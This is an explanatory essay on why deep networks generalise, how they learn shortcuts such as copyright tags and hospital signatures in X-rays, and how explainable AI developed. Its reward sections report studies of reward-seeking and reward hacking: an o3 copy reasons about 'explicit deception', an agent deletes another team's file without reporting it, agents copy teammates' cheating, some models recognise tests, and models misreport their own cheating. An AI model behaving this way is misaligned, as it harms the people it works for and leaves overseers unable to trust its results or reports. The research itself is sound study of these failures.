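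The experiments gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that experiment and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem where they could prove the answer. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. The model is a product of several matrices, which behaves like a network with several layers.

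They proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent does well on the same problem, so gradient descent is provably necessary here. But they also proved that, with suitable scaling and no non-linear functions, guess and check gets better as the model gets deeper, until it generalises perfectly. Products of random matrices give some intuition for both results. When the matrices are very wide, the entries of their product behave like independent random numbers, so measuring some of them doesn't help predict the others. When many random matrices are multiplied, the product tends towards a table whose rows are all multiples of a single row, which is the simplest kind of table.

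Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result in favour of random choice. They considered a ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D*, with its weights drawn evenly from all the settings that fit the training set. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could also have produced the right answers, the large one's error rate is at most about

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

apart from constants and logarithms. Suppose the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a network 10 wide and 3 deep would have been enough. The product is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. With 1.2 million examples and a constant of 1, the limit would be an error rate of 25%.

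The two results are compatible. Alexander and colleagues kept the number of measurements fixed while the width grew, and Madhow and Wang's limit also becomes useless in that case because it rises with *W*. The proof about width covers activation functions such as tanh but not the ReLU. Madhow and Wang's guarantee is weak when some labels are wrong, because the limit is then roughly *W* times the share of corrupted labels. In a network 1,000 units wide, one wrong label in a thousand would make the limit meaningless. Nobody can carry out their random draw for a large network, so the theorem shows that a clever training method is sometimes unnecessary, but not that real training works like a random draw.

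Litman and Guo (2026) argue in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that gradient descent also averages out noise. A real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction in batch after batch, while errors in individual labels push them in varying directions. After 100 steps of one unit each, consistent pushes move the weights 100 units, but random ones typically move them only about 10. Gradient descent may therefore matter most with noisy labels, where Madhow and Wang's guarantee is weakest.

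### Are large networks a special case?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theorists had the tools to explain all this long before 2012, and writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak in test error to work from 1989 and 1990. In 1995, the physicist David MacKay described fitting more parameters than data points as common practice among Bayesians.

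Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to *x*^150. Training minimises its error on the data plus a penalty, the sum of γ^*j* × *w*ⱼ² over all terms, where *w*ⱼ is the weight on *x*^*j* and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a weight on *x*^10 adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty as the same weight on the constant term. The polynomial fits the line when the data points lie on a straight line, but it uses the heavily penalised terms to fit the data when they are pure noise. Like Zhang and colleagues' networks, it can memorise random data and still generalise well from orderly data.

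The older vision systems are evidence for Wilson's view. Sánchez and colleagues' Fisher vector classifier learned 131,072 weights for each category from fewer than 10,000 photographs. The simplest bound gives a gap of at least 12, so it is useless for that system too, but few people called the system's success a mystery. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the built-in preference for small weights in such machines already offered an explanation.

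Wilson's preferred bound replaces the size of *H* with a preference among its members. Before seeing the data, someone gives each network *h* a number *P*(*h*), such that all the numbers add up to at most 1. The proof is the same as before, except that each network gets its own share, δ × *P*(*h*), of the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

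If every network gets an equal share, *P*(*h*) is 1/|*H*| and the bound reduces to the simplest one. But someone can instead choose a compression method in advance and give a network that compresses to *C* bits a *P*(*h*) of about 2^(−*C*). For a gap of 0.2 on ImageNet, only the network that training found then has to compress to about 17 kilobytes, and the others can be any size.

This bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Storing 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories takes about 12 million bits, and no compression method can do better on average. A network that reproduces them all can't be compressed below that size, so the bound on the gap is at least √(ln 1,000 / 2), or 1.86. Because this is above 1, the bound rightly gives no guarantee. A network trained on true labels may compress much further. Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this type to show, with 95%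 confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Others have obtained meaningful bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

These guarantees are valid, but they allow for more error than the networks actually make. Nagarajan and Kolter pointed out that many early ones applied only to a compressed or otherwise altered copy of the network. Wilson's bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. After training, larger networks often compress to a smaller size than smaller networks do, and Wilson calls the reason a "fascinating open question". Wilson also accepts that deep networks differ from older models in other ways, including how well they learn their own features.

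### Why should the simpler network be right?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations like Wilson's rely on the reputation of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Classical theory proved results about small sets of models, whether or not each model was simple. The newer explanations favour individual models that are simple, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe them. A model with a short description under one compression method can have a long one under another, and vice versa. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of individual models to generalisation as firmly as the classical theorems do for sets.

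Their point about language is right, but the contrast with classical theory is weaker than they suggest. Wilson's bound is a theorem about individual networks, and it holds for any *P*(*h*) chosen in advance, even one that favours complicated networks. But it guarantees a low test error only if some network with a high *P*(*h*) fits the data. Classical theory also depends on a good guess about the data made in advance. A small set of models guarantees a small gap, but the error is low only if the set contains a good model, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

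A preference for compressible networks may work well on photographs because each kind of data has its own structure that suits certain networks. The random hierarchy model is an attempt to specify one such structure, though only for artificial data. People may also add some simplicity when they collect, crop and label photographs. A broader explanation is that the world is simple in some general sense, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much.

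### From guarantees to measurements

Simon and colleagues propose to approach the subject more like physics, in a programme they call "learning mechanics". They want accurate predictions of how broad quantities such as the loss typically behave, which experiments can check, whereas classical theorists looked for guarantees that hold for any source of examples.

Researchers have made several kinds of progress in understanding deep networks. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, much as physicists solve the motion of an ideal spring, and can study others by treating their layers as infinitely wide. Engineers can tune some settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Researchers have also found patterns that hold across many networks. In one, called the "edge of stability", the curvature of the loss often rises during training until gradient descent is about to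 overshoot, then stays near that level.

One critic complained that theorists had lowered their ambitions so far that the programme was no longer interesting. They had once hoped to explain why training produces capable systems. The critic thought a new theory should offer either a clear insight that the old one lacked or surprising experimental results. After more reading and a discussion with a theorist, the critic later became slightly more optimistic, mainly about "mean-field" theories. These also describe very wide networks but, unlike the neural tangent kernel, allow the features to change during training.

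A forecast is less ambitious than a guarantee, but the old guarantee was of little use for the networks people wanted to understand. A good forecast would have helped the Toronto team, which a bound of 23.5 did not.

Such forecasts now exist in a limited form. Engineers train a series of small networks, plot the error against the amount of data or computation, and extend the curve to larger ones. If Nagarajan and Kolter's curve for handwritten digits continued, ten times as much data would cut the test error by about 63%. But they found the curve's exponent, 0.43, by training networks, and nobody can yet work out such a number from the images alone. Simon and colleagues list predicting these scaling laws among the field's open problems. Litman and Guo can use the changes in a network's answers to training examples to calculate the changes in its answers to test examples, but they need a record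 of the training run.

None of these methods predicts which photographs a network will get wrong or which features it will use. The bounds also hold only for new photographs from the same source as the training set.

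## How can a network score well and still have learned the wrong thing?

A network can do well on new examples from the same source as its training set and still fail at its job, because it may be able to score highly without learning what its designers wanted.

### From the goal to the finished system

Hospitals want to find patients with pneumonia quickly. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) simulated a screening system using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Turning the hospitals' goal into a working screening system takes several steps, and at each step people replace something they want with something easier to handle.

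The network's task was to predict whether a single frontal X-ray showed signs of pneumonia. Doctors diagnose pneumonia only if the patient's symptoms also fit, but the network had no information about symptoms.

Programs derived most of the dataset's labels from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a report counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. The researchers also shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes details that can matter for a diagnosis.

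The loss simplifies the goal further. The usual loss, −ln *p*, penalises a missed pneumonia exactly as much as a false alarm made with the same confidence, although the missed pneumonia may kill the patient. Because the loss depends only on the network's answers, the network can learn to use any property of an X-ray that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the lungs.

Finally, people use the trained network on other patients. Only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues set the network to catch at least 95% of cases, it found 38 of the 39 but also flagged about 2,900 X-rays without pneumonia, so it would save a hospital's radiologists little time.

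A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for the real goal. A test set usually comes from the same hospitals as the training set and gets its labels from the same programs, so it has the same faults. Testing on it can show whether the network does well on new examples of the proxy, but not whether the proxy is a good substitute for the real goal.

### Four kinds of failure

Test sets are meant to detect overfitting, since a network that has only memorised its training set does badly on them.

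Distribution shift occurs when the examples a network receives in use differ from those in its training and test sets. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a disease may become rarer. Even a network that learned a sensible rule can then make more mistakes.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test sets but is not the rule the designer wanted. It often causes harm when a distribution shift removes whatever it relied on.

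Even a perfect score on a badly chosen objective would not give the designer what they want. If a company rewards a program for the number of customer complaints it closes, the program can score perfectly by closing every complaint unread.

| Failure | Score on the training set | Score on a test set from the same source | Score on examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | High | Low | Low |
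| Distribution shift | High | High | Lower |
| Shortcut | High | High | Low if the shortcut no longer works |
| Badly chosen objective | High | High | Possibly high, but for the wrong thing |

Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since other hospitals use chest tubes too, the network could score well there, but it would miss patients who had not yet received a tube and who most need a diagnosis.

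### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, and 500 of them show horses. Of the horse photographs, 450 carry a photographer's copyright tag, and no other photograph does. A rule that labels tagged photographs "horse" and all others "no horse" is right about the 450 tagged horses and the 500 photographs without horses, so its accuracy is 95%. If someone removes the tags, the rule labels every photograph "no horse", and its accuracy falls to 50%.

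A test set from the same source would have tags in about the same proportions, so the rule would score about 95% on that too. A larger test set would only measure the 95% more precisely. The rule generalises well in the sense used in generalisation bounds, because its training and test errors are both about 5%.

The loss shows why training would favour the tag. A program that knows nothing gives every photograph a probability of ½ of showing a horse, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A program that uses only the tag can give tagged photographs a probability of 1. Of the 550 untagged photographs, 50 show horses, so it gives each of those a probability of 1/11. Its average loss is

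(450 × 0 + 500 × 0.095 + 50 × 2.40) / 1,000 = 0.17

The tag alone therefore removes about three-quarters of the loss. Learning what horses look like could remove only the remaining 0.17. Horses also come in many poses and colours, while a tag looks much the same each time.

The rule gets every untagged horse in the test photographs wrong. But to notice the pattern, someone has to think of scoring tagged and untagged horses separately, and they have no reason to when the accuracy is 95%.

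### The horse tags in PASCAL VOC

Networks have also scored well on real photographs after learning the wrong thing. Researchers named this kind of failure after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a careful examination found that Hans relied on slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it.

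Bach and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007. The two had almost the same average precision for horses, 80.5% and 81.6%. The researchers then used relevance propagation to make heatmaps showing which parts of an image each score came from. The deep network's score came mostly from the horse. In one photograph, nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for years.

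*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes experiments that confirmed what the heatmaps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's response but hardly changed the deep network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

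The classifier also used cues other than the tag. A program that grouped the classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs found four patterns: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide one, and hurdles or other surroundings typical of riding. Since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, the classifier could not have reached 80% without the other cues.

So the best-known case of this failure involved the older method rather than a deep network. Bach and colleagues argued that the Fisher vector classifier made up for its lack of depth by relying on surroundings. They measured this with a ratio:

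μ = (average relevance of a pixel outside the object's box) ÷ (average relevance of a pixel inside it)

The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which people mostly photograph against water and sky. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier trained only on the 2007 edition. Deep networks can also learn shortcuts, and the one in the later study recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture.

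### Networks that could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues measured their networks with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They trained one network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on four sets of new X-rays:

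| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

It may seem odd that the network did better on the two hospital systems together than on either alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the combined test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

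(1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. A network that can tell the hospitals apart therefore gains a large advantage on the combined set, which disappears when all the X-rays come from one hospital.

They also trained a separate network only to name the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. The hospitals' equipment and image processing had probably left traces across the whole picture.

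This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, because the hospital detector was a different network. The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, always with pneumonia in 5% of the whole group, and trained a network on each:

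| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. A buyer who compared only the scores from the training hospitals would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

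The falls in Indiana are less certain than the gains at the original hospitals. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the balanced network's 95% confidence interval there, 0.645 to 0.819, overlaps with those of all the other networks. In the first table, the joint network's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was lower than its 0.931 for Mount Sinai and NIH combined, but no lower than its results for either one alone. The network mainly lost the advantage it got from recognising the hospital, rather than its ability to detect pneumonia.

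More extreme cases appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a network could answer correctly by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained this way relied on such shortcuts and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

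Using data from only one hospital does not fully solve the problem. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy on portable X-rays, and that pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). They discovered only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it and 0.67 on the other, which covered a longer period. A shortcut or a plain distribution shift could explain the drop, and the two AUCs alone are not enough to tell which.

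### Features that people would not choose

A tag is obviously the wrong reason to answer "horse", but features that belong to the object are harder to judge. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". Texture is a reliable clue in ordinary photographs, where cats have cat fur, so networks could do well in the contest without preferring shape.

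Bach and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that their deep network recognised sheep by shape, because its heatmaps highlighted the outline of the animal. Its average precision on sheep was 74.0%, compared with 49.6% for their Fisher vector classifier, which relied on the texture of the wool. Heatmaps are weaker evidence of shape recognition than Geirhos's pictures, because a highlighted outline may only mean that the network responded to short stretches of edge. Bach and colleagues also pointed out that the wool was hard to detect in the deep network's low-resolution images. A network may therefore use shape in one setting and texture in another, depending on which is easier to detect in the images.

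Sometimes two rules fit the training set equally well. If every horse in the set stands on grass and nothing else does, a network that detects grass will score exactly as well as one that detects horses. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained networks several times with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on the usual test set, but their accuracy differed noticeably on tests that imitated difficult real conditions. Developers therefore could not use the usual test score to identify which network would perform best in those conditions. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the networks already scored almost the same on such data.

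Adversarial examples show how strange a useful feature can be. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. An attacker can use the network's own gradients to find out which way to change each pixel. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the model has 150,528 inputs, as many as the 2012 network, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by

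150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by only about 0.04. A model can therefore be very stable against ordinary noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples often come from features that help to classify photographs, although many researchers had regarded them as a defect, like random gaps in what the network had learned. They altered photographs slightly until a trained network gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and then labelled each photograph with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. But a second network trained on it classified normal photographs far more accurately than guessing would. The alterations must have contained information that helps a network recognise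 cats, because the second network could not have learned to do so from the visible dogs.

Adversarial examples differ from the horse tags, which were an accident of one collection. Ilyas's features also worked on new, unaltered photographs, but they were fragile, since a change that people can't see was enough to reverse them. Training with the label "cat" did not limit the network to features that people can see.

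### Is the data to blame?

One could object that this has little to do with black boxes. The tags were in the photographs, and the differences between hospitals were in the X-rays. A learning method that uses them is working as designed, so the remedy would be better data.

The experiment with the five groups of patients supports the objection. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at both hospital systems, the gap between the original hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared, and they didn't need to understand any of the network's weights to do this. Simple models don't protect against bad data either. One easily readable model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because the hospital had given patients with asthma more intensive care.

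But doctors noticed the asthma rule because they could read it. If the Fisher vector classifier had produced a readable rule linking the corner tag to horses, someone would have found the tags in 2007. Its opacity hid the gap between what it learned and what people wanted, though it did not create that gap. Advice to use better data is only useful when people know what is wrong with the data they have. Zech and colleagues could balance the rate of pneumonia because they suspected that it mattered. They discovered the reversed colours only by looking through the images after a network had separated the two departments perfectly.

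People can find a gap without seeing inside a network. Two good methods are testing it at another hospital and changing one thing in the input, such as the tag. But testing elsewhere shows only that something is wrong, not what, and it misses shortcuts that work at every hospital, such as chest tubes. Changing the input requires researchers to suspect something first. In the horse case, that suspicion came from heatmaps, but heatmaps are less likely to help when the clue is spread across the whole picture. A heatmap that highlights the lungs can't show whether the network responded to pneumonia there or to traces of a hospital's scanner.

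### When the target is a reward

Supervised learning provides a right answer for each example, whereas in reinforcement learning a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The designer has to represent the goal with a formula or a judge, so the same kinds of failure occur.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People compared short video clips of two attempts and chose the better one, and the system learned to predict and earn their approval. In some runs the hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges rewarded these attempts because they saw them from a single camera angle.

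*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes a similar case in an Atari pinball game. A network had learned to play better than people, but heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It moved the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong pushes. The strategy scored very well in the Atari game, so the fault lay in the objective.

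A system can also learn the wrong thing when its reward is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. The paper compares it with Zech's X-ray networks, because in both cases the behaviour looked correct during training. The coin is therefore a shortcut problem, unlike the hand and the pinball game, whose objectives were badly chosen.

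Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a more general shortcut. Developers now train large language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour, so developers can't tell from the score which one the model has learned.

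The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The models then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed the tool to finish. The effect of the grader is

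gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards finishing) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

The researchers applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training:

| Copy of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
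| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents had to describe two parties who disagreed. In a first attempt, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models often inferred that everyone else shared them. A model that has learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code may adopt that style because it infers that users like it too, which would not be reward-seeking.

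They checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, but it may also mean the method is somewhat biased towards the grader. Such a bias would not easily explain why the gap grew during o3's training. The researchers found the same growth with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, although the increase was small or uncertain on some sets. Results for conflicts between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

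Reward-seeking is harder to correct than a reliance on copyright tags. An engineer who knows about the tags can add photographs of untagged horses, and the shortcut no longer works. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score highly on any new graded task, including tasks that developers add to discourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training alone will not remove the tendency.

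### How often do current models cheat?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model can do this out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult software tests, without a general tendency to work out what graders want. Still, reward hacking and that tendency seem to be connected. After reward-hacking training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

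The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These agents are language models that can act, for example by running programs. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

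Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. It had achieved the stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. The rates are imprecise because there were so few scenarios, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, so cheating at high rates is not an inevitable result of current training methods.

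A low rate is harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised that they were being tested. One model treated a conflict between the grader and the company's leaders as a trap and sided with the leaders. Another sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check is still reward-seeking, but it would get an excellent score.

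How often a model cheats also depends heavily on its instructions and on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Visible tests are the simplest kind of proxy objective, because a program can pass them without solving the problem. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

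People can ask a language model what it did or read the reasoning it writes down, which they could not do with image classifiers. In Højmark's experiments, the late copy of o3 often stated its choice explicitly. In one case it reasoned that it would send the promise and then use the tool anyway, and called this "explicit deception". But written reasoning does not always reveal such thinking. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled attempts, Anthropic found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

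Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had attempted to cheat whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged it, they often described it as allowed, though AISI could not rule out that some had misunderstood the rules.

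## How did explainable AI arise, and who asked for it?

In the 1970s, a doctor could ask a program called MYCIN for its reasons and get an accurate list. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University to advise on treating serious bacterial infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules, which the team had written by hand with the help of specialists. One ran roughly as follows:

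If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6).

MYCIN worked backwards. To decide whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, through other rules or by asking the doctor. A doctor who didn't see the point of a question could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW after a conclusion displayed the rules that had led to it. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, the combined certainty was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8, which anyone could check by hand.

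Explanation was easy because the program only had to display the steps it had carried out, and specialists had already put those steps into words that doctors use. But the steps sometimes left out what people most wanted to know. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, discussed one that advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so MYCIN could not display it. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that such early systems' explanations fell short of what users needed, and that the systems were too brittle for the complexities of the real world.

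A program could also print every step of a trained network's calculation, and the printout would be just as accurate as MYCIN's. But for the 2012 network, it would be far too long for anyone to read. Most of the quantities in it would also have no name, because nothing in training requires units to match the words people use.

### Rules from trained networks

In the 1990s, researchers tried to recover readable rules from networks after training. The best-known method was TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996. TREPAN builds a decision tree that imitates a network, and it needs only the network's answers:

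1. Collect the network's own answers to the training examples, whether or not they are correct.
2. Find the question that best separates the examples by those answers. It can take the form "Are at least two of these three conditions true?", which resembles the way a unit adds up evidence.
3. If few examples reach a branch of the tree, invent more and get the network's answers to those too.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches a size limit.

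Craven and Shavlik measured how often the tree and the network gave the same answer on new examples, which they called fidelity. Suppose the tree gives the same diagnosis as the network for 95% of patients. For the other 5%, the tree explains a diagnosis that the network did not make, and a doctor who sees only the tree can't tell which patients these are.

This approach suits inputs that people have names for, such as symptoms. With photographs, the tree's questions would be about single pixels, such as "Is pixel 40,213 brighter than 0.3?", and people would learn little from them about what a dog looks like.

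People usually trace the term "explainable AI" to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso about a training game for the US Army. Players commanded computer-controlled soldiers, and after a mission they could pick a soldier and ask what he had been doing and why. Programmers had specified the soldiers' behaviour, so the explanations came from recorded steps, much as in MYCIN. The term therefore predates the ImageNet result by eight years and first described a system that was not a deep network.

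### Looking inside the winning network

The first well-known attempt to explain the 2012 network came within about a year. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was "no clear understanding of why [convolutional networks] perform so well". Without that understanding, they argued, researchers could improve such networks only by trial and error.

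People could already look at the filters in the first layer, because each is a small grid of colours. Filters in later layers take other feature maps as input, so their weights don't form a picture. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced a unit's activity back to the pixels that had caused it:

1. Run a photograph through the network, choose one strongly active unit and set all other outputs in its layer to zero.
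2. Undo the pooling. If max pooling reduced a block of 0, 3, 0 and 0 to a single 3, the computer has recorded that the 3 came from the second position. It puts the 3 back there and fills the rest with zeros.
3. Apply the ReLU, so that no value is negative.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which means flipping each one vertically and horizontally, to spread the values back over the area they came from.
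5. Do the same for each earlier layer until the pixels are reached.

The reconstruction is only approximate, because pooling loses information. For each feature map they examined, Zeiler and Fergus made reconstructions for the nine strongest responses among the validation photographs. Second-layer maps responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer maps to text and to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer maps responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

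Their other probe was simpler. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer became "tennis ball". This suggested that the network recognised the dog rather than the scene around it.

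The two probes could give different results. In a photograph of a car, the most active map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. A clear picture of what activates one unit may therefore reveal little about why the network gave its answer. The grey square tests the answer directly, but if either of two wheels is enough for the network to recognise a car, covering one at a time will make both seem unimportant.

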